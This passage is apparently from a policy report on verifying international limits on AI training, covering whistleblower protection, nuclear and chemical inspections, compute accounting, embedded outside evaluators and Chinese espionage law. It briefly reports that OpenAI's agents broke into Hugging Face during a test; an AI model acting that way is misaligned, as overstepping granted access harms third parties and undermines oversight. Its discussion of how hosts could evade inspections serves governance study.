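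Reporters and outside experts compared the documents' format with that of other classified Chinese papers, cross-checked signatures and matched the contents with public notices. They also questioned former detainees and camp employees. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur living in the Netherlands, later said she had received the documents in June 2019, about five months before publication. She also said she had received death threats and that Chinese security officers had questioned her former husband in Dubai and tried to make him spy on her. She went public in December, hoping publicity would protect her. The fate of whoever took the documents out of the Chinese system is not publicly known.

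Journalists found an especially good way to test a larger set, the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker obtained and news organisations published in 2022. The BBC asked Uyghurs abroad for the names and identity numbers of missing relatives and found matches in the files. A forger would have struggled to invent these matches, and the check required no further contact with anyone inside the police. The method may be less useful for AI, because mass detention affects hundreds of thousands of families who can confirm details, while a secret training run might have no outside witnesses.

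The Associated Press reported in December 2019 that officials in Xinjiang were responding to leaks by deleting data and tightening controls on information, which would make it harder for later insiders to copy data.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. They passed about 100 reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but restricted American access to him. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

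A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all American intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. American officials had already labelled one supposedly corroborating source a fabricator, but his report stayed in use. Satellite images also showed a wall where Curveball had said that lorries drove in and out. Analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary or meant to deceive, and once they accepted that explanation, they no longer counted the images against him.

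CIA officers did not question Curveball themselves until March 2004. The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than four years after he began making them. He told the Guardian in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Germany had given him asylum and, according to press reports, money and a flat, so he fared much better than Vanunu.

Curveball would have looked like a strong candidate under most of the AI proposals. He had relevant training, had worked at a real site that he could describe, and needed protection. A verifier who checked only his identity and access would have been reassured. She would have needed a second source whose information did not come from him, and her own interviewer to question him.

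### How checking a report can expose its source

An analyst who receives leaked job logs can first check that the number of chips, the running time and the total FLOP agree, and that the site has enough cooling. But a competent forger would make these consistent too. A detail that few outsiders could know is much better evidence. Suppose the logs record a two-day shutdown in June, and an archived thermal image from one of those days shows no heat from the chillers. The analyst can make that comparison without telling anyone that she has the logs.

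Whoever receives a leaked file from an engineer will eventually want to know the engineer's job, who else can open the file, and whether last month's logs are available. Good answers would make the report more credible, but each also narrows the list of suspects if it reaches the state. If 300 people work on the project, 40 can open the file and six downloaded it that week, the security service has six people to question. A request for more documents may lead the engineer to make another download that none of the other five made.

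Trying to authenticate an insider's report can expose the insider, as happened in the United States in 2017. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, mailed The Intercept a classified report on Russian hacking. To authenticate it, the outlet showed a copy to the government. Creases suggested that someone had printed it, and the agency found that six people had done so. Winner was the only one whose work computer showed email contact with The Intercept. The FBI arrested her before the story appeared, and a court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

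Acting on a report can expose the person who made it, even if the verifier keeps her name secret. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an employee who reports a concern shortly before an auditor arrives. If only a few people knew about the problem, the employer can guess who reported it. The paper proposes that the auditor choose some targets partly at random.

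The number δ measures the protection. The employer's chance of correctly detecting a particular report can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ, however it analyses the sequence of audits. If δ is 0.1, the audits improve the employer's chance of guessing correctly whether that report exists by at most 5 percentage points. For someone who files three reports, the limit rises to 15 points.

The simplest method is to ignore the reports some of the time and pick a site at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this is nearly useless at a strict privacy level. With ten sites, a purely random choice misses the most-reported one 90% of the time. With the privacy parameter δ set to 0.1, the simple method would still miss it at least 80% of the time. Adding random noise to running totals of reports does better in their simulations, but it works best when one site has many more reports than the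 rest.

In a closed state there may be only one report. The same guarantee then hinders the verifier, because at a δ of 0.1 a single report can raise the chance of an audit at that site, at any given time, by at most 10 percentage points. An inspection that would happen only if an engineer had spoken is evidence that someone did.

### Rewards and planted informants

Financial rewards have worked well for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. The commission could check their claims by demanding the bank's records, but a verifier has no such power over a ministry in a closed state.

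Large rewards also attract fabricated evidence. In the earlier example, leaked job logs with a likelihood ratio of 50 raised an analyst's estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to about 85%. Suppose she had a 50% chance of receiving such logs if the violation was real and a 1% chance if it was not. If a well-publicised reward attracts convincing fakes and raises that 1% to 5%, the ratio falls to 10 and the same logs raise her estimate only to about 53%.

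Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. This discourages fraud, but it could leave an honest engineer waiting years for money even though she is in danger immediately. Governments may also see rewards as payment for defecting from one's country, according to the draft treaty's commentary.

A state can also send false informants, either to clear a guilty site or to have inspectors embarrass themselves at an innocent one. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, revealed that almost all of the CIA's supposed agents in Cuba were working for the Cuban government. Several reports that agree are therefore weak evidence if one security service could be controlling all the informants.

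Too much suspicion also does harm. The CIA suspected that Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet officer who defected in 1964, was a plant, and imprisoned him for more than three years before concluding that he was genuine. Verifiers can reduce both errors by asking informants for facts that others can check from abroad, and by giving little weight to accounts supported only by the informant's confidence.

### What whistleblower law covers

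The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. Richter and Kusner note that such rules protect the reporting channel but do not limit what an employer can infer from a later audit.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may exclude an electrician or an ordinary engineer who notices an undeclared cluster. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, would cover more workers, including contractors.

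The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026, is more relevant to closed states because it concerns smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected, require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and give informants an update every 30 days. The bill could help a shipping clerk at an American server maker, but an engineer in a Chinese data center would gain less, because there may be no fine to share if the smugglers have no assets within American reach, and regular messages from the US government could incriminate her.

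Employment laws protect people by letting them sue an employer in a court that the employer obeys. They do little for someone whose own government is hiding the project, controls the courts and may call her report espionage. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private evaders but low against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach people working on another government's project.

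Asylum addresses the danger more directly, and the United States has offered it to useful defectors before. According to the draft treaty's commentary, a 1949 law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists. But refugee law normally protects people who have already left their country, and a state that guards its AI researchers may hold their passports. The commentary acknowledges that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need a supplement to cover AI whistleblowing.

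The draft treaty would also have governments offer asylum to whistleblowers' families and provide safe travel documents. But those documents work only if the home state honours them, and moving a spouse and children out before a report appears may alert the authorities. Parents, siblings and former colleagues usually stay behind. An engineer willing to risk prison herself may still keep quiet because she cannot get her parents out.

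### Whether a large secret project would leak

The argument that an insider would report a secret training project begins with the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These counts leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each of N people has an independent chance p of reporting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The values of p below are invented.

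| People who know | If p is 0.1% | If p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 287 | 25% | 3% |
| 1,254 | 71% | 12% |

The answer depends heavily on p, for which there is little evidence. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it at about four in a million per year in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). At that rate, even a group of 1,254 people would have only a 0.5% chance of a leak each year. He based the estimate on three secrets that came out, so it is weak evidence about secrets that were kept. People also do not decide independently whether to leak, and one arrest may deter everyone in a building.

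The historical evidence on whether insiders expose large secret programmes is mixed. The Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people from the early 1970s, but Western governments had no senior insider's account until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. The Manhattan Project had more than 100,000 workers, most of whom did not know what they were making. The atomic bomb stayed secret from the American public, but Soviet intelligence learned of it from sources among the scientists. A rival government can therefore learn a secret years before an independent organisation that could publish it.

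A state that expects whistleblowers can also limit how many people work on the training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that a small team in one secure building could in principle carry out a centralized run. Baker and colleagues see a serious weakness in every method that relies on staff, because a state could use only a few well-vetted, closely watched people. They also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could talk, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data center.

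A large project would probably leak something, most likely its location or an odd purchase, because many people know such things and may not realise they are sensitive. Its purpose is easier to keep secret, since a government can confine that knowledge to a few people and watch them. Hearing nothing from insiders is therefore weak evidence that there is no secret project. If a secret cluster is thought to be 10% likely, and insiders would have a 30% chance of revealing a real one, their silence lowers the probability to about 7%. If vetting has cut their chance of revealing it to 3%, silence lowers the probability only to 9.7%.

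## What inspectors and auditors have established inside closed states

An engineer who leaks job logs takes the risk herself, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe her. Inspectors with a right of entry can count the chips and ask for the logs openly, but the host state decides where they can go and who listens to their interviews, and it can end the visit. Nuclear inspectors in Iran, chemical weapons inspectors in Syria and factory auditors in Xinjiang have all worked under such limits.

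### What inspectors could do at a data center

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could also put seals on the racks, which would show if someone had opened them but wouldn't prevent it.

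Seals suit uranium better than AI servers, because a container of uranium can stay shut for years. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days, or about four a day. Technicians may not need to open a rack for every fault, but they would break seals often. Inspectors would have to live near the site or rely mostly on cameras.

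The paper also describes "compute accounting", a way to check what the chips have been doing. The owner keeps a register of everything the chips do, verifiers check it, and the owner then shows that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

For example, 10,000 H100s supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verifiers can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 hours are enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the earlier assumptions. Over a year, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but six times a limit of 10^24 FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unverified 5% could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

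Verifiers could check the register by re-running randomly chosen segments on other computers. If a tenth of the segments were false and a re-run always exposed a false one, checking thirty would give a 96% chance of catching at least one. The owner would have to hand over a fixed copy of the register before learning which segments the verifiers had chosen.

Small samples are therefore enough in principle, but re-running the work requires a cluster that both sides trust not to leak code or data. Baker and colleagues list building one among the unfinished tasks. Researchers also need to develop tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while serving another purpose.

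| Task | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, fitting seals and cameras | how many chips a site has and whether any have left | possible now, with physical access |
| Visiting a suspected site at short notice | whether that building contains an undeclared cluster | possible now, with physical access |
| Measuring power | how much work the chips could have done | meters exist, but a tamper-proof system and reliable ways to interpret the readings do not |
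| Limiting bandwidth | that a group of chips cannot take part in a large training run | probably feasible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Intercepting traffic between chips | whether the traffic matches the declared work | needs devices and analysis that both sides trust |
| Re-running samples | whether the register is accurate | needs a cluster that both sides trust |

Limiting bandwidth is unusual because it prevents a violation instead of detecting one. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text to customers but not the updates that ordinary distributed training requires. Methods such as Streaming DiLoCo need much less bandwidth, so the limit would have to be tighter than one meant to block only ordinary distributed training.

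What inspectors can find at a suspected site depends on how much warning the host gets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no state has ever done so. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens its inspectors' access, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting.

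A crew could remove 1,000 chips, which fit in about 125 servers, in 108 hours, but would have to leave the cooling equipment behind. Deleting the logs might take minutes. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because uranium leaves traces. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium. A finished training run leaves no such residue, so an inspector who arrives late may find the chips without learning what they trained.

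### Iran before and after inspectors lost access

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA kept seals and cameras at Iranian sites and regularly measured the uranium stock. In July 2019 its inspectors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the deal's cap on enriched uranium. In January 2023 inspectors on an unannounced visit to the Fordow plant found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran attributed the higher enrichment to unintended fluctuations. Inspectors could therefore discover things at a known site that the host had not disclosed.

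Iran reduced inspectors' access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began withholding camera recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but the IAEA later said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not fully reconstruct the record.

An AI inspector would have a similar problem after a gap in monitoring. She could recount the chips, as nuclear inspectors can reweigh uranium, but she could not recover what the chips had computed. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 29-day gap would be long enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

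The gap in Iran has now lasted about a year and a half. The IAEA stopped its inspections when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety reasons, according to what the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) presents as the text of the agency's latest report. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He may have been right about the law, but his reply did not regain access for the inspectors.

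A new arrangement signed in Cairo that September lasted until November, when Iran declared it void. Radio Farda (2025) reported that inspectors reached some undamaged sites after the war, but not the bombed ones. Another war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September, but as of 13 November they had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

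The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, for 13 June 2025, is 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency cannot say how much exists now or where it is, and reports that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly adds that this is a failure of verification and does not prove that Iran diverted anything.

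Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, one day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that satellite images show vehicles near a tunnel complex in Isfahan, but that inspectors cannot tell whether the plant contains nuclear material. The agency would need to inspect the plant to find out, even though it has Iran's declaration and satellite images.

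### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. International teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was an achievement, but it covered only what the government had chosen to declare.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon had reasons to doubt Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Samples from a military research site contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared there. The government kept changing its explanations, and from 2021 it refused a visa to the inspection team's lead expert. The inspectors could say that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the missing weapons.

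Inspectors found some of Syria's chemical weapons only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets had been found at several undeclared sites, and that it had reason to believe there were about 100 such sites, according to AP (2026). AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reported that the finds were around Hama, Homs and Latakia, strongholds of the old government.

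Syrian teams did much of the searching, and OPCW inspectors then verified the finds. SANA (2026), the Syrian state news agency, reported finds of 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. It said Syria had arrested 18 people linked to the old programme, including senior officers and scientists, and had learned more from the arrests about what remained. Inspectors had visited 32 suspected sites by then. The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, so the OPCW's confirmation matters.

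In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The search continued, and in November a team identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and arranged interviews with witnesses (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

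For most of a decade, inspectors with treaty authority could not find weapons that Syrian teams helped them find within a year and a half of the change of government. Someone verifying AI training might do somewhat better by comparing a country's declaration with foreign chipmakers' records of sales to that country, though these records would miss smuggled and domestically made chips.

### Factory audits in Xinjiang

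Clothing brands and other companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In September 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that five auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany and RINA of Italy, would no longer do labour audits in Xinjiang.

In an advisory that July, the US government had explained why such audits might not be credible. Auditors might have to use a government interpreter who misrepresented what workers said, and workers under pervasive surveillance were afraid to tell the truth. The authorities had also reportedly detained or threatened some auditors.

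When surveillance deters workers from speaking, interviews that produce no complaints prove little. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the workers at a factory are coerced and an auditor interviews 40 people. If each coerced worker has a 20% chance of admitting it in private, the auditor has about a 98% chance of hearing from at least one. If surveillance cuts that 20% to 1%, the auditor's chance falls to 18%. An auditor who gave forced labour a 50% chance beforehand, and who heard no complaints under surveillance, should lower her estimate only to about 45%.

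Volkswagen commissioned an audit of a plant in Urumqi that it owned with a Chinese partner. In December 2023 its consultant, Markus Löning, reported no signs of forced labour among the 197 employees. Chinese lawyers did the on-site work, including 40 interviews. Löning told the Financial Times that employees who knew of a problem could not say so in an interview, and that the result rested mainly on documents. According to later reports based on a leaked copy of the audit, the lawyers had streamed the interviews to their firm's office in Shenzhen. The interviews could not show that the plant had no forced labour, though that may well have been true.

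In October 2020 the Better Cotton Initiative, an industry body, stopped its work in Xinjiang and called the operating environment untenable. The following March its Shanghai office said that audits since 2012 had never found a case of forced labour in the region. Both statements could be true, but a reader who saw only the second would probably have concluded that there was none.

An AI inspection would depend less on interviews than a labour audit does, because verifiers could re-run some of the work. But if the owner had left a cluster off the register, interviews might be the only chance of finding out about it.

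### Conditions for a credible result

Inspectors need to choose the sites themselves. Suppose three of 100 suspected buildings contain undeclared clusters, and inspectors visit 20 at random. They have a 49% chance of entering at least one of the three. If the host can exclude any five buildings, it will include those three among them, and the chance falls to zero. Publishing the refusals would recover some of the lost information, because the host would have to explain why it refused those five.

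Staff interviews have to be private, and the inspectors, not the host, must choose whom to interview.

Evidence needs a chain of custody that the host cannot interrupt. Chemical weapons inspectors seal their samples and send parts of them to more than one laboratory. For a computer file, both sides can record a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since it was copied, so the verifier still has to test whether it was accurate then.

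Inspectors also need the right to report that they could not reach a conclusion. The IAEA used that right in Iran, and its board referred the country to the UN Security Council in September 2026. A commercial auditor's client usually wants a pass or a fail, and an auditor who can give only those answers will be tempted to treat missing evidence as a pass.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

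AI's closest equivalent to resident inspectors is a voluntary arrangement at two American companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Two months earlier, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Earlier evaluators had much less freedom. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that companies often gave evaluators limited access, information and time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that in June OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's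 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported this while the magazine's parent organisation was suing OpenAI.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

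Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

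OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | internal systems, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | agreed material bearing on whether models could secretly work against their developers |
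| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves a list of staff and must hear of substantive talks with anyone else |
| Publishing | no company veto, but narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reporting limits | METR can publicly challenge redactions | Apollo can list what it could not assess |

Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. But an employee who wants to expose a problem may hesitate if her employer has to approve the conversation.

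The other three agreements are narrower. METR will examine one large training run, a smaller task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. These terms still fall well short of Altman's promise.

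OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious with the new assessors.

There is little evidence yet of what embedding evaluators in AI companies adds. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had also reviewed Anthropic's reports before it had anyone embedded there. Better access also cannot fix weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, said that test results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test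 setting.

### Why a company's invitation is not a state's consent

Anthropic can invite METR because it controls its own offices and the US government does not stop it. A company in a closed state could do the same only as long as its government tolerated it. It could also show visitors only its own computers, so they could miss a secret state programme in a ministry's building.

The American companies also had reasons to invite evaluators, and a closed state may lack those reasons. They faced a federal inquiry and public anger over the July attack, and they had signed a White House accord that called for outside assessment. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). None of this requires the US government to admit a foreign inspector to a military data center.

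Suppose 40% of states without a hidden cluster would let a leading company invite foreign evaluators, and 30% of states with one would do the same because the cluster is at another site. An invitation would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a hidden cluster from 10% to only about 7.7%. Iran's admission of inspectors to Bushehr is similarly weak evidence about its enrichment sites.

### The host state's case for refusing

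A government may have good reasons to keep inspectors out even if it is hiding nothing. A data center may do intelligence work alongside commercial work, and an inspector's notes on its power supply would help anyone planning to bomb it. Iran has accused inspectors of spying, and after two wars it could fear that their findings would guide another attack. So its refusal to let them in is weaker evidence of diversion than it would have been in peacetime.

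Commercial secrets are also a concern, since someone who copied a trained model would get the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A Chinese company could make the same argument about a foreign inspectorate and would have more reason to worry. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, accept that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

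The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this concern by letting a host cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototype devices to measure plutonium from weapons behind a barrier and display only a red or green light. They never put the system into use. The host had to trust that the device did not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to trust that the host had not rigged it.

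Verification devices for AI would have the same problem. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's memory against the declared work, and an enclosure around both would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some Nvidia chips can already run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data, but a determined state may be able to break the chips' security.

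A pilot with Google in August 2026 tested a related idea. According to MINT Research, Google DeepMind staff said that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. This could help an evaluator whose questions are secret, such as a government testing for cyberattack skills. But Google took part willingly, so the pilot is weak evidence of how such a system would perform against a host trying to defeat it.

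These designs protect what a data center computes, but they do not hide where it is. A government that wants to keep a military site's location secret would still have to let inspectors in. It could cover the equipment and let them check only that the building has no large AI cluster. That might satisfy both sides at an ordinary command post, but not at a military site that runs thousands of AI chips.

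## Laws under which verification work can be punished

Unlike an inspector, a resident who photographs a data center for a foreign research group does not have the host state's permission, and she may be breaking several laws at once. The text of a law shows what prosecutors could charge her with, but not how often they do. A broad law that officials rarely use may be less dangerous than a narrow one they enforce strictly.

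### What China counts as espionage

Under the 2023 version of China's Counter-Espionage Law, a person can commit espionage without working for a foreign government. Most of the acts listed in China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), involve an espionage organisation or its agents. But under Article 4, any foreign organisation or individual, and any Chinese person who colludes with them, also commits espionage by stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing state secrets, intelligence or other material "related to national security or interests". A foreign nonprofit that counts AI chips could therefore come under the law even if no government pays it.

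The word "illegally" gives a defendant some protection, since passing on a published tender is not obviously illegal. But the law does not define "national interests". In June 2023 the US government warned businesses about the law's undefined terms, according to Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023). China Law Translate, a translation service, had earlier called the new version "probably less consequential than some imagine".

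That calmer view is plausible because the Criminal Law was already broad. Article 111, as published in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), punishes anyone who steals, spies on, or illegally buys or provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation or individual. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but it can be life in especially serious cases, and Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm is extremely serious.

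"Intelligence" in Article 111 does not have to be secret. The Supreme People's Court defined it in 2000 as anything that concerns the nation's security and interests and is not public, or should not be public under the relevant regulations. The court also linked the punishment to the number of documents and their level of secrecy, of which China has three. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* includes the court's text and a partial translation.

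| What someone illegally sends abroad | Sentence |
|---|---|
| one or two documents at the lowest level, or intelligence that is not a state secret | up to 5 years |
| three or more at the lowest level, or one at the middle level | 5 to 10 years |
| three or more at the middle level, or one top-secret document | 10 years to life |

If an engineer has leaked one low-level job log and a verifier asks for two more to check it, sending them doubles the engineer's maximum sentence from five years to ten. Serious damage to national security can raise the sentence regardless of how many documents are leaked.

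Security officers can also punish people without a criminal trial. The later articles of the Counter-Espionage Law, also in China Daily's text, allow up to 15 days' detention and a fine, usually capped at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), for espionage that does not amount to a crime. The same penalties apply to anyone who knowingly helps a spy with money, labor or premises. A driver, for example, could be liable only if he knew why his passenger wanted to pass a data center.

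The law gives people around a local partner reasons to report her. Citizens have a duty to report espionage, the state rewards those who do, and a participant who surrenders may escape punishment. Officers can examine phones and computers, and anyone they question about espionage must provide information. An office manager who holds a list of a foreign group's sources therefore cannot lawfully withhold it from them.

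### State secrets and data in China

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence (LexisNexis, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024) notes that the revision kept the old, broad definition of state secrets. Officials have to follow a legal procedure to classify something, which in principle lets people know clearly what is off limits.

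In practice, outsiders may not be able to tell what is secret. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which compares the Chinese texts, shows that the authorities announce what counts as secret only "within the relevant scope", which may not include the public. If investigators are unsure whether a document was secret, the secrecy authorities decide during the case. A person can also be convicted over a document without a secrecy mark, but under the court's interpretation only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it concerned national security.

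Article 36 requires state bodies to protect data that become secret when combined. Verification works largely by combining records. For example, a tender may give the number of servers, a construction notice the size of the substation, and a job advertisement the name of the military unit. Although the duty falls on state bodies, officials could apply the same reasoning to a researcher who assembled the dataset.

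The law also makes it harder for an insider to accept an offer of asylum. Staff with access to secrets need approval to go abroad, and their right to leave the country remains restricted for a period after they quit.

Article 64 adds a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but still need protection. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not define them clearly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that work secrets mainly concern government agencies and related bodies. If so, the category poses a greater risk to an engineer at a state computing center than to one at a private company.

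Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval (China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021)). The US Commerce Department's export enforcement office would probably count as such a body. A foreign university would not, but sending data to one could still break other rules, because companies need a security assessment before they export what China classes as "important data".

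### Mapping, foreign NGOs and supply-chain inquiries

Foreigners need official approval to survey or map any part of China, under Article 8 of the Surveying and Mapping Law (translation held by the UN's FAO). Those who break the rules face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan and, in serious cases, an order to leave the country, according to China Daily's *Penalties rise for illegal mapping* (2017). One snapshot of a building is unlikely to count as mapping, but a series of photographs with coordinates, taken to build a database of sites, comes closer. CTILS's *Navigating China's Digital Map Regulations* (2025), written for carmakers, warns that collecting map data without a licence can also break anti-espionage law in severe cases.

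A separate Chinese law, in force since 2017, requires foreign non-governmental organisations to register an office with the police or file their temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Chinese people and organisations may not take money from, or act for, a foreign group that has done neither. Such a group would therefore put a resident in breach by paying her to visit data centres, even if everything she saw was public. Registering would avoid the breach, but the group would have to tell the police what it planned to do.

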